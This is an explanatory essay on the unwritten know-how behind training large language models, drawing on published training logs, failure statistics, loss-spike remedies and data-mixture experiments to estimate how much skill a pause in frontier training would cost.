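# Unwritten know-how in training large neural networks, and how fast it is lost when work stops

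## What it takes to train a frontier model, and which parts are not written down

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models in existence at a given date. The companies that train such models publish some of their methods in technical reports and sometimes in code. This published part is codified knowledge, recorded so that others can use it. The rest is tacit knowledge, which people use in their work without having written it down, and in some cases without being able to. The tacit part may be large. Lewis Tunstall, who trains language models at the company Hugging Face, says in *The Secrets to Training World-Class LLMs* that most of the decisions that mattered never reach the final paper.

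The balance between written and unwritten know-how would matter if frontier training stopped for a time, for instance because governments agreed to halt it. The papers and code would survive, but some of the engineers would have left and the rest would be out of practice.

### One model from plan to release

DeepSeek-V4-Pro is a useful example because the Chinese company DeepSeek described most of the work behind it in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). DeepSeek estimated that the model trailed the best models of the time by three to six months in reasoning. It has 1.6 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) is an inside account of how engineers made decisions while training SmolLM3, a model about five hundred times smaller.

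Work begins with ablations, small experiments that change one choice and compare the result with a baseline. Hugging Face ran more than a hundred of them for SmolLM3. The ablations and debugging used 161,280 hours of chip time, compared with 276,480 for the main run. To limit its risk, DeepSeek kept many components it had already validated, and it concedes that the resulting design is rather complex. It plans to find out later which components are essential, so anyone who copies the recipe today has to copy all of them.

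Developers next forecast the large model's loss, the number that training reduces and that measures how badly the model predicts its data. They use a scaling law, a fitted curve that predicts the loss from model size, data and computation. Computation is roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters in use at any one moment and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in training. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with 49 billion parameters in use and 33 trillion tokens, this is about 10²⁵ operations. Developers also use small runs to predict good settings for the large one, above all the learning rate, which determines how far each training step moves the parameters. Choosing these settings is becoming a matter of following a procedure. *Let's Scale Step by Step* (2026) describes a two-step method that predicted the learning rate for a model of 155 billion parameters. The first stage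 of the run, 10 trillion tokens long, passed without a loss spike, a sudden rise in the loss. This shows that the rate was not too high, though it could still have been lower than ideal. Developers must still judge how much risk to accept. Hugging Face found that a rate of 0.0003 did slightly better than 0.0002 in short tests, but chose the lower rate because it feared instability over a long run. By its account, performance stays close to its best across a wide range of settings, so the choice matters little.

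DeepSeek lists the kinds of data it trains on (mathematics, code, web pages and long documents) but leaves out the data mixture, the proportions in which they enter training. Other developers publish their proportions, but these do not always work for another developer's model. Hugging Face tried a published recommendation of 25% code, saw its model's English test scores fall, and settled on 10%.

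Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage, in which the model learns to predict text. DeepSeek gives more detail about this stage than any other, including the schedule for lengthening the training texts from 4,000 tokens to a million. When a loss spike occurred, its software returned to a slightly earlier point in training and switched on a protective mode "for a certain period". DeepSeek does not say how long that period was, and it admits that it does not properly understand why the remedy works.

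Pretraining yields a base model, which continues text and does little else. Post-training turns it into an assistant. DeepSeek trained more than ten specialists in mathematics, coding and other fields, first on worked examples and then by reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. It then trained a student model to imitate them all. The student minimises a weighted sum, w₁D₁ + w₂D₂ + …, in which each D measures the gap between the student's predictions and one specialist's on text the student has written. The weights determine which specialist the student follows when they disagree. DeepSeek says the weights typically depend on each specialist's relative importance, but does not publish their values.

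Evaluation comes last. Scaling laws forecast a model's loss, but Glenn Lockwood notes that nobody knows its precise capabilities until it exists and people have examined it. Besides public benchmarks, DeepSeek used its own tests, including 30 coding tasks selected from about 200 supplied by its engineers. It also asked 85 of its developers and researchers whether the model could become their main coding tool, and 52% said yes while 39% leaned towards yes. DeepSeek does not say what result would have led it to hold the model back.

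### What "tacit" means

In *Tacit Knowing*, the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi (1962) started from the fact that we know some things we cannot tell. A cyclist keeps her balance without knowing how, and can ride well even if she believes an entirely wrong theory of it. Polanyi thought this was because we attend to the whole performance and rely on its details, which we know only through what they contribute. If we turn our attention to the details, the performance breaks down, as when a batsman looks at his bat instead of the ball. He thought recognition worked the same way. A medical student can learn the symptoms of a disease from a textbook, but the knowledge is useless until he learns at the bedside how to apply it.

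The sociologist Harry Collins (2000), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire*, drew the boundary wider. For him tacit knowledge is whatever scientists can pass on through personal contact but which "cannot be, or has not been" set out in formulae, diagrams or words. He distinguished five kinds:

- Concealed knowledge: the host hides a trick, or the journal has no room for it.
- Mismatched salience: the two sides attend to different variables, so the host does not think to explain and the visitor does not know what to ask.
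- Ostensive knowledge: showing conveys it and words do not.
- Unrecognised knowledge: a habit matters and nobody has noticed.
- Uncognizable knowledge: abilities such as speaking one's native language, which people acquire without knowing how they do it.

Collins later reclassified tacit knowledge as relational, somatic or collective. He also complained that Polanyi had made it seem more mysterious than it is. Lynne Kiesling quotes the passage in *New Work on Tacit Knowledge*.

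His sapphire case suggests how long it can take to pass on such know-how. For about twenty years, physicists at Moscow State University had reported sapphire crystals with quality factors of up to 4 × 10⁸ (the higher the factor, the more slowly vibrations in the crystal die away). Until 1999, no one elsewhere got much past 5 × 10⁷. A Glasgow team then measured more than 10⁸, after spending a week in Moscow and hosting a Russian physicist for two separate weeks. A Russian book had already mentioned that the thread holding the crystal needs a film of fat, but it could not convey how much, which the experimenters learned to judge by eye. They also learned patience from their visitor, who would vary the set-up for days before he believed a disappointing number.

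Collins attributes only part of the delay to missing tacit knowledge, and a visit was not the only way to replicate the result, since an Australian group briefly reported its own replication that same summer. Still, after years of reading without success, a few weeks of working beside someone who had the skill led to a replication.

### Secret, unrecorded, or hard to put into words

People who speak of "unwritten" know-how in AI often run together cases that a halt would affect quite differently.

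Some of this knowledge is recorded but kept secret, such as DeepSeek's data mixture and its distillation weights. Both must exist in exact form, since the training software needs them as inputs, and a company that keeps its files will still have them after five idle years. Secrecy slows rivals, but a developer can end it by publishing. For *Olmo 3* (2025), the American institute Ai2 released its data mixtures, the larger pools of text behind them and every intermediate checkpoint (a saved copy of the model part-way through training). Interconnects' *Olmo 3* adds code and training logs to that list. Secrecy therefore can't explain why a newcomer with enough chips might still struggle to repeat the work.

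Other know-how could be written down in a sentence, but no one has done so. When the SmolLM3 engineers replaced the program that feeds text to the model, the loss curve became noisier. At least one of them remembered that badly shuffled text had caused small spikes years before. They checked, found that the new program read each document straight through, and reshuffled the data in about an hour. A line in a manual would have worked as well as the memory. Such know-how is lost when the staff leave, but it is also the easiest to preserve.

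Some of this know-how is hard to put into words. Stas Bekman, quoted by Hugging Face, compares loss curves to heartbeats and sorts them into good, bad and worrying. These labels help only someone who can already see the difference, which a novice, like Polanyi's medical student, can't yet do.

How much belongs in this last group is less fixed than it looks. Cho, Funk and colleagues (*Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, 2026) had GPT-4o read conversations in which expert and novice tutors answered children's mistakes in mathematics, and write out the steps the experts seemed to follow. Novices who received those steps came closer to expert level than novices who received guidance drawn from interviews with expert tutors. GPT-4o also scored the replies, and experienced tutors checked a sample. If the finding carries over to model training, a company facing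 a halt should save records of what its engineers did, and worry less about getting them to explain it. But a tutor's reply is a few lines long, while an engineer may spend days rescuing a training run, so applying the finding to model training is a large extrapolation.

### Where the know-how sits, and how each store fails

The first store of this know-how is people. Hugging Face calls training a learning-by-doing discipline, and says that a team that trains a model every quarter improves much faster than one that trains a model every year. If practice builds the skill, the skill presumably fades without it, and other industries have measured how fast this happens. Hugging Face estimates that two or three people could now pretrain a model like Llama 3, which Meta released in 2024. A company could therefore lose its pretraining skill if a couple of people resigned, and could regain it by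 hiring a couple more.

Some knowledge belongs to a team rather than to any one member. *Personal or Collective Knowledge*, a review of Collins's later work, describes his view that one important form of tacit knowledge resides in society and that individuals feed on it like parasites. Collins had whole societies in mind, but a laboratory also has collective knowledge, such as an understanding of who must tell whom what. At Hugging Face, that understanding was incomplete. The post-training and pretraining groups had not agreed on which abilities to protect, and one important test was ready only days before release. When a team disperses, this kind of knowledge is lost even if every member stays in the profession.

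Code seems more durable. It can replace human skill entirely, as with DeepSeek's automatic response to loss spikes, an example of what Collins called a "turnkey" method. But code can fail when the conditions it runs under change. SmolLM3's original data loader worked well in every short test but slowed the full run, because it built an index that grew with the planned number of steps. Code also leaves out agreements that its writers took for granted. In *PRAXIS* (2026), an AI coding agent that lacked one such agreement wrote a well-formed program that failed every test, and nothing in the code showed that anything was missing. New hardware is the most difficult change, but the move can succeed. In *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), engineers moved the smaller DeepSeek-V4 model to 128 Huawei Ascend chips, using Huawei's own training software, and completed 800 steps of post-training with no failed steps.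 Full-scale pretraining would be a much harder test.

Records of experiments survive well but lose their meaning. The Glasgow notebooks contained entries such as "switched from George-grease back to Fred-grease", which help only a reader who knows what those names refer to. The equivalent in AI is a loss value stored without the name of the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, because losses measured with different tokenizers are not comparable.

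Finally, Cameron Wolfe's *Olmo 3 and the Open LLM Renaissance* calls a trained model's parameters "only a shallow snapshot" of the process that made them, since neither the data nor the recipe can be recovered from them. But an old model can be very useful for comparison. One trillion tokens into the SmolLM3 run, the loss looked healthy, yet the model was scoring below its smaller predecessor at the same point in training. The engineers noticed only because they had kept the predecessor's checkpoints. They found that the chips splitting the work of each layer had all started from the same random seed, fixed the problem, and restarted training from the beginning.

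### Forgetting, obsolescence and the question

Know-how can also lose its value through obsolescence, when people still remember it but the hardware or method it concerned is no longer used. DeepSeek-V4 kept its predecessors' method of predicting several tokens at once and most of their data processing, but it replaced the attention mechanism (the part of the network that relates each token to earlier ones), the optimizer for most parameters, and a stage of reinforcement learning. Tunstall, answering questions on the forum Hacker News as lewtun, expected the playbook to stay relevant for as long as the Transformer does, the network design that language models share.

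During a halt, people would probably keep forgetting know-how, but it would become obsolete more slowly, because frontier methods change largely through frontier training. New generations of chips are an exception, since they can make methods obsolete even when frontier training has stopped. Know-how would also have become obsolete without a halt, so counting obsolescence as forgetting would overstate the loss caused by the halt.

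The idle period is the time without frontier training. The rebuild time, R, runs from the decision to resume until a newly trained model matches the frontier as it stood before the halt. R₀ is what the rebuild time would be if every person, team and record came back exactly as it was. It is well above zero, since the training run alone takes weeks or months. The delay caused by lost know-how is R − R₀. In a small example, SmolLM3's seed fault took up about a week of a roughly three-month project, and a team that had known of it beforehand would have saved that week.

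We assume throughout that the chips, datasets and stored models survive the halt, to isolate the effect of know-how. A real agreement might go further and dismantle data centres as well. Engineers could then relearn much of their craft on small models while new data centres were being built, so forgetting would add less to the total delay.

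## Equipment failures and unstable runs in published training logs

Training logs come closer than any other published record to showing this know-how in use. In 2022 Meta released the log its engineers kept while training OPT-175B, a model built to match OpenAI's GPT-3. According to Teague (2022), apparently no team had released such a log for a large language model before. Teague's *Has It Trained Yet?* includes unofficial minutes of a talk by Susan Zhang, one of the engineers. Her team did by hand much of what software does today, so the log is a baseline for judging how much skill has since been automated.

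### OPT-175B

The team had five engineers and access to about 1,000 chips for three months. They calculated that training would take 33 days without interruptions. They spent the first month on about ten false starts. The engineers began with settings from other work in their laboratory, moved towards those published for GPT-3, and often undid a change soon after making it. A bug in the code that divides the model among chips caused some of the trouble.

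The main training run described in *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) used 992 Nvidia A100 chips and took about two months. Hardware failures led to at least 35 manual restarts. Each time, engineers paused the run, tested the machines, removed the suspect ones and resumed from the last checkpoint. They replaced more than 100 machines. Because that exceeds the number of manual restarts, Zhang and colleagues infer that software also restarted the run automatically at least 70 times. Zhu, Sun and colleagues, in *Characterizing GPU Memory Errors*, report, based on the logbook, that errors took up 18 of 54 days, or about $1.1 million at the $2,500 an hour they give.

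A dead chip is fairly easy to recognise. When the loss suddenly rose, the engineers often had to guess why.

One guess involved the number format, FP16, a 16-bit format in which very small numbers round to zero. To protect small gradients (the numbers used to update each parameter), the software multiplies the loss by a large factor, and lowers that factor whenever a result grows too big for the format. The engineers noticed that when the loss diverged, the factor tended to fall towards zero while the outputs of the last layer rose sharply. They did not know what caused what, but they used the pattern to choose where to restart. They went back to a checkpoint where the factor was still at least 1 and the last layer's outputs were about to shrink, lowered the learning rate, and resumed training, which kept the run going. Resetting the factor alone sometimes worked.

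They also suspected the optimizer, the procedure that turns gradients into parameter changes. They were using AdamW and tried to make it imitate a simpler optimizer, stochastic gradient descent, by giving it extreme settings. After several runs they discovered that one setting had never taken effect, which made the results worthless. They then switched to stochastic gradient descent itself, but progress stalled and they went back to AdamW.

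The engineers also suspected GeLU, a formula that each layer applies to its intermediate results. It contains a cube, which can turn a large number into an enormous one, so they replaced it with the simpler ReLU. They rearranged a multiplication in the same restart, so nobody can say which change helped, if either did.

Teague's minutes describe no formal experimental process behind such choices, most of which came out of debate within the team. The engineers also trained a model with 66 billion parameters and found it even less stable than the larger model, although instability usually increases with size.

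Some of this skill became obsolete. In the talk, Zhang attributed the choice of FP16 over the bfloat16 format to an oversight. Bfloat16 also takes 16 bits but covers a far wider range of magnitudes, and training in it normally needs no protective factor. Once developers switched to bfloat16, they no longer had to choose a restart point by the factor's value, so a team returning from a halt would not need to relearn how.

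### Why one bad chip stops the rest

The largest Llama 3 model, which Meta trained in 2024, has 405 billion parameters. At two bytes each they fill 810 gigabytes, about ten times the memory of one chip, and training needs several times more for gradients and the optimizer's own records. Engineers therefore have to spread the model out. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes four methods, which Meta combined:

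- Tensor parallelism cuts each large table of parameters into slices, so that several chips share the work of every layer.
- Pipeline parallelism gives each group of chips a few layers, and the intermediate results pass from group to group.
- Context parallelism cuts a long text into segments and spreads them over several chips.
- Data parallelism runs many copies of the model on different text, and the copies pool their gradients after every step.

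Meta ran 128 copies of the model on 16,384 chips, with 128 chips to a copy. No copy can finish a step until all of them have pooled their gradients, so if one chip stops, the other 16,383 wait. A slow chip can also hold back thousands of others, and it is harder to find because it reports no error.

### How often failures happen, and what they cost

During 54 days of Llama 3's pretraining, Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions, about 78% of them due to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. That is one every 54 × 24 / 419 ≈ 3.1 hours. If chips fail independently, the average time between failures is T = M/N, where N is the number of chips and M is the number of chip-hours per failure. Llama 3 used 16,384 chips, so M is 3.1 × 16,384, or about 51,000 chip-hours, and a single chip would run for almost six years between failures. With 100,000 such chips, T falls to half an hour. OPT-175B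 had about 105 hardware restarts in two months, which gives an M of about 14,000, so its equipment failed more than three times as often per chip.

Later measurements suggest that half an hour was optimistic. In *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters*, Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) tracked two of Meta's research clusters for eleven months. Based on the less reliable cluster, they project a failure every 1.8 hours on 16,384 chips, which would mean one every 18 minutes on 100,000. In *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026) also give 18 minutes for Meta's training at that scale. But their regular job on about 32,000 chips had only 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day. With the usual eight chips per server, that rate would mean one interruption every 50 minutes on 100,000 chips.

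The failure rate per chip varies a great deal, even within one company. In one of the research clusters it ranged from about 2.5 to 17.5 failures per 1,000 server-days in a single year. A driver bug caused most of the failures in late 2023, file-system connections became a major cause the next spring, and a few bad network links pushed the rate up that summer. Operators lower the rate by finding such causes one after another. After a halt they would probably have to repeat some of this work, because new software versions and new kinds of job bring new faults. New machines add to the problem. *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) attributes a higher risk of faulty chips to training on a cluster that had not yet entered regular service.

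*FFTrainer* (2025) describes the steps that delay a training run's restart after a failure. By default, the communication software waits ten minutes before it treats a chip that stops responding as failed. Replacement machines need several minutes to install their software. The chips must then re-establish their connections, which took 1,000 seconds in one system with 2,048 chips, and load hundreds of gigabytes each. The run also loses all work since the last checkpoint. Developers typically save a checkpoint every 30 minutes, so an average failure destroys 15 minutes of work.

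Kokolis and colleagues give a formula for the share of time that goes into useful training. Leaving out the time it takes to write checkpoints and to wait for machines, it reads:

useful share ≈ 1 − (u + c/2) / T

Here u is the restart time, c the interval between checkpoints and T the average time between failures. With a ten-minute restart, half-hourly checkpoints and Llama 3's failure rate, the share is 1 − 25/186, or about 87%. If T is 18 minutes, each failure loses more time than the run gains between failures, so training makes no progress. Even with a checkpoint after every step, ten-minute restarts would leave only 8 of every 18 minutes for training, or 44%.

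### What software now handles

Engineers have found ways to reduce both u and c. Health checks shorten the search for the fault. On Meta's research clusters, software checks every machine every five minutes for problems such as memory errors, broken links and missing file systems. If it finds a serious fault, it removes the machine immediately and restarts the job elsewhere, but if the fault is minor, it waits until the job has finished before removing the machine.

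ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, has automated most of the remaining steps. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that copies each machine's part of the checkpoint into the memory of other machines when the network is idle, so it can save after every training step while slowing training by less than 0.9%. The system also keeps tested spare machines ready. A job on 1,024 machines needs only four spares, because more than four machines rarely fail at once.

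When a run stops, the system tries simple remedies before complicated ones. In 19 large jobs, removing a machine that the checks had flagged solved 33% of failures, trying again solved 23%, and undoing the engineers' latest code change solved 9%. Only about 1% needed the most elaborate remedy, a search for a machine that computes wrong answers without reporting an error. The system does this by grouping the machines in two different ways and rerunning a small version of the job on each group. Suppose machines 0 to 23 form six groups of four, and the fault shows up in the group from 12 to 15. The system then regroups the machines by the remainder after dividing each machine's number by six, and the fault shows up in the group with 1, 7, 13 and 19. Only machine 13 belongs to both groups, so the system removes it.

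Meta changed the training method because faster restarts would not have been enough for 100,000 chips. When a chip breaks, the system that Salpekar and colleagues built drops only the copy of the model using that chip, and the other copies keep training. The repaired copy fetches the current parameters from the others while they train, then contributes a gradient of zero to the next exchange, after which its state matches theirs. The stall per failure fell from ten minutes to three. The engineers measured the stall on 98,000 chips, but they tested the effect on the model's quality on only 256 and extrapolated.

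| Run | Chips | Share of time in useful training |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-175B (2022) | 992 | roughly 55–67% |
| Llama 3 (2024) | 16,384 | over 90% |
| ByteDance, from Wan and colleagues | 9,600 | up to 97% |
| Meta's regular job, from Salpekar and colleagues | about 32,000 | 95–97% |
| Meta, whole job restarts | about 100,000 | 44% |
| Meta, copies restart separately | about 100,000 | 80% |

The OPT-175B range is an estimate. Thirty-three days of computing in about 60 days gives 55%, and 36 days out of 54 without errors gives 67%. Not all developers define the share the same way, so small differences between rows mean little.

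Staff now have to intervene far less often. People handled about a third of OPT-175B's hardware restarts. Meta counted only three interruptions in Llama 3's training that required significant manual intervention, less than 1% of the total.

The failures that still need people are hard to diagnose. In Meta's job on 32,000 chips, 37 interruptions came from numerical errors, including silent data corruption, in which a chip computes a wrong value without reporting an error. Engineers traced them to seven machines, in investigations that took from several hours to several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring parameters out of two trillion suddenly jumped above ten million, and the engineers worked out which machine held them. ByteDance's system takes 71 minutes on average to resolve a run whose loss is no longer a valid number, compared with a minute and a half for an ordinary chip error. Nvidia's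 own diagnostic program finds only 70% of the chips that corrupt data. Meta has since built a tool that runs the same short training job on many servers and looks for results that differ, so software is taking over part of this work too.

People also stop runs on purpose. ByteDance's staff did so 9,582 times in three months to change code or data, accounting for 17% of all incidents on its training platform. In two long runs, such changes made the computation 25% and 58% more efficient than at the start. One new feature, for training on long texts, caused several crashes when the engineers first used it. Automatic recovery makes such changes easier, but someone still has to know which ones are worth making.

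### What causes a loss spike

A spike in the loss often begins with an oversized update to the parameters, which can have several causes. *Marin 32B Spike Fixing*, an open log of a model with 32 billion parameters, reports that a jump in the size of the updates always came before a jump in the loss.

One cause of instability is growth in the attention scores, which determine how much weight a token gives to an earlier one. Each score is q·k/√d, where q (the query) is a vector from the later token, k (the key) is a vector from the earlier one, and d is the number of entries in each vector. The softmax function then turns the scores into shares of attention proportional to e raised to each score. Scores of 1 and 2 give shares of 27% and 73%. If the parameters that produce q and k grow until the scores are 10 and 20, the shares become 0.005% and 99.995%. Nearly all the attention then goes to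 one token, and a small change in the parameters can shift it abruptly to another.

Numerical precision is another cause. The FP16 format cannot hold numbers above 65,504. In *Avoiding, Recovering From and Understanding Instabilities*, Bekman and Foreman (2024) point to a standard routine that multiplies two matrices and then scales down the result. If an entry in the product is 100,000 and the scaling factor is 0.1, the final value should be 10,000, which FP16 can hold, but the intermediate value is too large. Multiplying each matrix by √0.1 beforehand gives the same answer without the overflow. The OPT engineers made this change when they also replaced GeLU. For Llama 3, Meta added up gradients in a 32-bit format for a similar reason.

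The training data can also contribute to instability. While training PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters, Google's engineers saw dozens of spikes in the loss at irregular intervals and never found the root cause. Bekman and Foreman list the cause as a bad combination of a batch of data and the state of the model at the time, so the text may have been ordinary.

Susan Zhang said that many of OPT-175B's problems were hard to reproduce at smaller scale, but some kinds of instability do appear in small models. Training can become unstable, for example, in the number formats on newer chips that let a block of numbers share one scaling factor. The Kempner Institute's *Characterization and Mitigation of Training Instabilities in Microscaling Formats* describes a small artificial network, without an attention mechanism, that becomes unstable in the same way as full language models. Researchers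 can train it repeatedly with identical data and starting values, changing only the number format, so engineers could keep practising at least this part of the craft on modest equipment during a halt.

### From rewinding to built-in fixes

In 2022, engineers usually dealt with loss spikes without fixing their cause. PaLM's engineers returned to a checkpoint from before the spike, skipped a few batches of data and resumed training. *Foundation Model Engineering*, an online guide, describes engineers watching their dashboards around the clock so that they could step in this way. They had to judge when to do so, because many spikes pass on their own and an unnecessary restart from an earlier checkpoint discards useful training.

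Developers have since tried to prevent spikes by design. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, published one such fix in its 2025 technical report on the model Kimi K2. The method, QK-clip, limits the attention scores directly. Each layer contains several attention heads, which compute their scores separately. For each head h, the software records S, the largest score in the current batch. If S exceeds a threshold τ, which Moonshot set at 100, the software shrinks the two parameter tables that produce the queries and keys:

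γ = τ/S, W_q ← √γ · W_q, W_k ← √γ · W_k

The score is a product of a query and a key, so scaling both by √γ multiplies the score by γ and brings it down to the threshold. If S is 400, γ is 0.25, so both tables shrink by half and the score becomes 100. Kimi K2 shares part of its keys between heads, and the full rule treats that part separately. Moonshot saw scores pass 1,000 in a smaller trial without the clip. It trained Kimi K2 with the clip on 15.5 trillion tokens and reported no loss spikes.

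Moonshot did not repeat the full run without the clip, so one smooth run does not prove that the clip was necessary. Other developers avoided trouble by other means. Meta saw few spikes in Llama 3's pretraining and never had to correct a diverging run. DeepSeek-V3 trained on 14.8 trillion tokens without a rewind, according to *Foundation Model Engineering*. Moonshot also had a special reason to worry about attention scores, because they grew more readily under Muon, the newer optimizer it used.

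Reports from 2026 give mixed evidence that stability has become routine. *Let's Scale Step by Step* describes training on ten trillion tokens without a loss spike. Spikes returned with DeepSeek-V4, which used a new attention mechanism and optimizer, and DeepSeek's software rewound the run much as PaLM's engineers had done by hand. The new components may not have caused the spikes, but stability achieved with one design evidently did not fully carry over to the next.

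Published remedies can also fail. In the *Marin 32B Spike Fixing* log, the engineers put a tighter cap on gradients, skipped steps with abnormal values and limited the size of updates, but none of this made much difference. Eventually the loss spiked and did not return to its earlier level. Even with published techniques available, the engineers had to find out which ones suited their model.

### The SmolLM3 restart

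Hugging Face had to restart SmolLM3's training because the chips shared a random seed. A layer's parameters start as random numbers, and under tensor parallelism each chip generates the numbers for its own slice. With the same seed, all the chips generate the same numbers, and the layer begins as several copies of one slice. The model still trains without a spike or crash, but it learns less well than it should.

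A test on a single chip cannot reveal this, because there is no second slice to duplicate the first. Hugging Face's experience with its own training framework, Nanotron, did not help either. It lists Nanotron as battle-tested because the framework had already been used to train the StarCoder and SmolLM models.

Hugging Face generally advises starting from a proven design and changing one thing at a time. Kimi K2 started from DeepSeek-V3's design, and the first Qwen models started from Llama's. A developer who does this gets the fixes built into the design without having to know what problems they solved. After a halt, a new team could do the same if it only wanted to rebuild the most capable models from before the halt. The training software is harder to reuse. Megatron-LM, which Moonshot used for Kimi K2, has about 93,000 lines of core code, and Hugging Face rates it hard for beginners.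 TorchTitan, a newer framework, has about 7,000 lines but has been tested in fewer large runs.

### Does private skill turn into software?

At best, engineers learn a fix by experience, someone publishes it, and it becomes a default setting that nobody needs to think about. Restarting after a hardware failure has come close to this. Kokolis and colleagues describe how operators usually add a health check after someone reports an odd failure that no existing check covers. The measured failure rate then often goes up, because faults that had gone unnoticed are now counted. PyTorch, the most widely used framework, now includes tools that record what each chip was doing when a job hung.

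Foreman's *Pretraining LLMs* (2026) spends about an hour teaching people who know supercomputers but may be new to language models how to keep a run alive, including the use of checkpoints and automatic restarts. Guidance on choosing among the published recovery methods took longer to appear. Before *FailBench* appeared in October 2026, no published study had compared the main methods on the same cluster under the same failures, and the choice rested largely on the experience of whoever had to make it. *FailBench* tests eight methods with seven ways of dividing a model among chips, and offers a procedure for choosing a method based on the failure rate, the size of the saved state and the checkpoint interval.

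But the best systems belong to particular companies, and a published description is not the same as working code. The Salamandra engineers had to requeue each interrupted job by hand, years after Meta had automated most of its restarts, though they note that standard scheduling software can do much of this. DeepSeek automated its remedy before it understood why the remedy works. Some of the skill also becomes private again whenever developers move to larger clusters or new chips. Wan and colleagues report that diagnostic tools lag behind new hardware, so engineers need their own workarounds in the first months. One diagnostic tool caused a fault by removing a limit the operators had set on chip speed.

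Automation could also weaken people's remaining skill at handling failures. Someone who sees three serious faults in two months gets less practice than someone who handles 35 restarts, and the three faults are likely to be harder. None of the logs measures this effect, and AI agents that diagnose failures may make it matter less.

A run that needs 60 days of computing takes about 63 days if 95% of the time is useful, and about 109 days at OPT-175B's 55%. A developer that had lost every improvement in reliability since 2022 would therefore finish about a month and a half later. This is an upper estimate for a halt in which the code survives, assuming the run is no larger than today's reliable ones. A run using the old methods on 100,000 chips might not finish at all. The estimate also excludes faults like SmolLM3's, where the run finishes on time but produces a worse model.

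### What the logs leave out

Few developers publish logs. ML Engineering's *Resources* (2024) lists the public logbooks its author knows of, all from 2021 to 2023. Most of the people who wrote them were not working on the most advanced models of the time. OPT-175B, for example, roughly matched GPT-3, which was two years older. Published logs don't show whether the companies with the most advanced models have better automation than anything described here or depend more on a few experienced people.

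Ordinary technical reports are even more selective. Meta reports three significant manual interventions for Llama 3 but does not explain what it counted as significant, and the count does not include the work of the people who wrote and maintained the automation.

Even a frank log omits what its writers took for granted. The OPT logbook records each change to the learning rate, so another team could copy the sequence exactly, but the engineers mostly worked out the reasons for those changes in conversation. A team with different chips or data would need those reasons more than the numbers. By Collins's account, the engineers themselves may not have known which of their habits mattered.

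## Small-scale experiments on choosing data and judging results

Much of the judgment in training a model goes into decisions made before the main run, so the logs of that run record little of it. The choice of data mixture is the best documented of these decisions. In *Olmix*, Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026) describe the method Ai2 used for Olmo 3. To test it, they trained billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens from 64 sources. A model trained on their best mixture needed a third of the training steps to match one trained on the same sources in proportion to their size.

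Developers usually look for such a mixture by experimenting on test models, which resemble the large model in design but have far fewer parameters, and then use the best mixture in the main run, according to the survey *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026). Microsoft AI trained several thousand smaller models while looking for the mixture for the model described in *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026). Nobody could afford that many runs at full size, since pretraining the model took 30 trillion tokens on 8,192 chips.

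### Predicting a mixture, with an example

Chen and colleagues describe three steps that many methods share. The developer trains small models on different data mixtures, fits a formula that predicts test results from the mixture, and searches for the mixture with the best predicted results.

Suppose a developer has 850 billion tokens of web pages, 100 billion of code and 50 billion of mathematics, and wants to train on a trillion tokens. Let w, c and m be the shares of web pages, code and mathematics, which add up to 1. Chen and colleagues recommend at least 3 × (number of sources + 1) test models, which makes 12 here. For each test, the developer fits a formula of the form

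loss = k + e^(xw + yc + zm)

where k, x, y and z are the numbers that best match the results of the 12 models. Suppose there are three tests and the fits come out like this (the numbers are invented):

- general knowledge: 0.5 + e^(−2w)
- coding: 0.5 + e^(−3c)
- mathematics: 0.5 + e^(−4m)

In a real fit, every source would affect every test. If the developer used the sources in proportion to their size (85% web pages, 10% code and 5% mathematics), the predicted average loss would be 1.08. The lowest predicted average is 0.88, with 32% web pages, 35% code and 33% mathematics. But a run with that mixture would go through the 50 billion tokens of mathematics more than six times, and too much repetition makes a model worse. With a limit of four passes, code can make up at most 40% of the mixture and mathematics at most 20%. The best mixture within those limits is 40% web pages, 40% code and 20%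 mathematics, with a predicted loss of 0.90.

The mixture with the lowest predicted loss is usually not the best one, because the small models and the fitted formula both contain errors. Chen and colleagues got better results when they penalized mixtures for departing from the sources' natural proportions. With the penalty they recommend, the chosen mixture in the example shifts to about 46% web pages, 34% code and 20% mathematics, and the predicted loss hardly changes.

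Until recently, a newcomer would have had trouble finding out how to set up such a search. Published methods used from 20 to more than 500 test models, with between 1 million and 400 million parameters, usually without explanation. Each method had its own formula, which was reported to fit well. Chen and colleagues found that different formulas do best with different numbers of test models, which may explain the disagreement. They also found that test models with 1 million parameters are unreliable, although RegMix, an influential earlier method, recommended that size. The "1M" model in RegMix's public code actually has closer to 15 million parameters, which is enough. People who ran the code would therefore have got good results without knowing why, but anyone who rebuilt the method from the paper alone would have used models that were too small.

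Ai2 has since published code and default settings for the whole procedure. The procedure also accounts for developers continually adding and revising datasets, which earlier methods mostly ignored. Freezing the proportions among the unchanged sources kept 95% of the benefit of a full new search with 74% fewer test runs. *RegMix-D* (Zhao, Miao and colleagues, 2026) uses the test models' whole loss curves to plan a mixture that changes during training. It beat RegMix with a quarter of the computation for test models, though its large model had only a billion parameters.

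### How often small models pick the wrong winner

These methods assume that if one mixture beats another in small models, it will also do so in a large one. *Data Mixing as Mixture Experiment* (2026) notes that this is why RegMix's developers mainly checked whether small and large models ranked mixtures in the same order. Predictions from small models can be far from the large model's actual loss and still be useful, as long as they rank the mixtures correctly.

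In *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025), Ai2 tested whether small models can be used to choose training data for a larger one. The researchers trained models on 25 collections of text, in 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters and with three random seeds. For each of the 300 possible pairs of collections, they checked which one produced the better billion-parameter model on ten multiple-choice benchmarks, and whether smaller models gave the same result. The results at 150 million parameters matched for about 80% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. A model of that size takes about 2% of the computation of a billion-parameter one.

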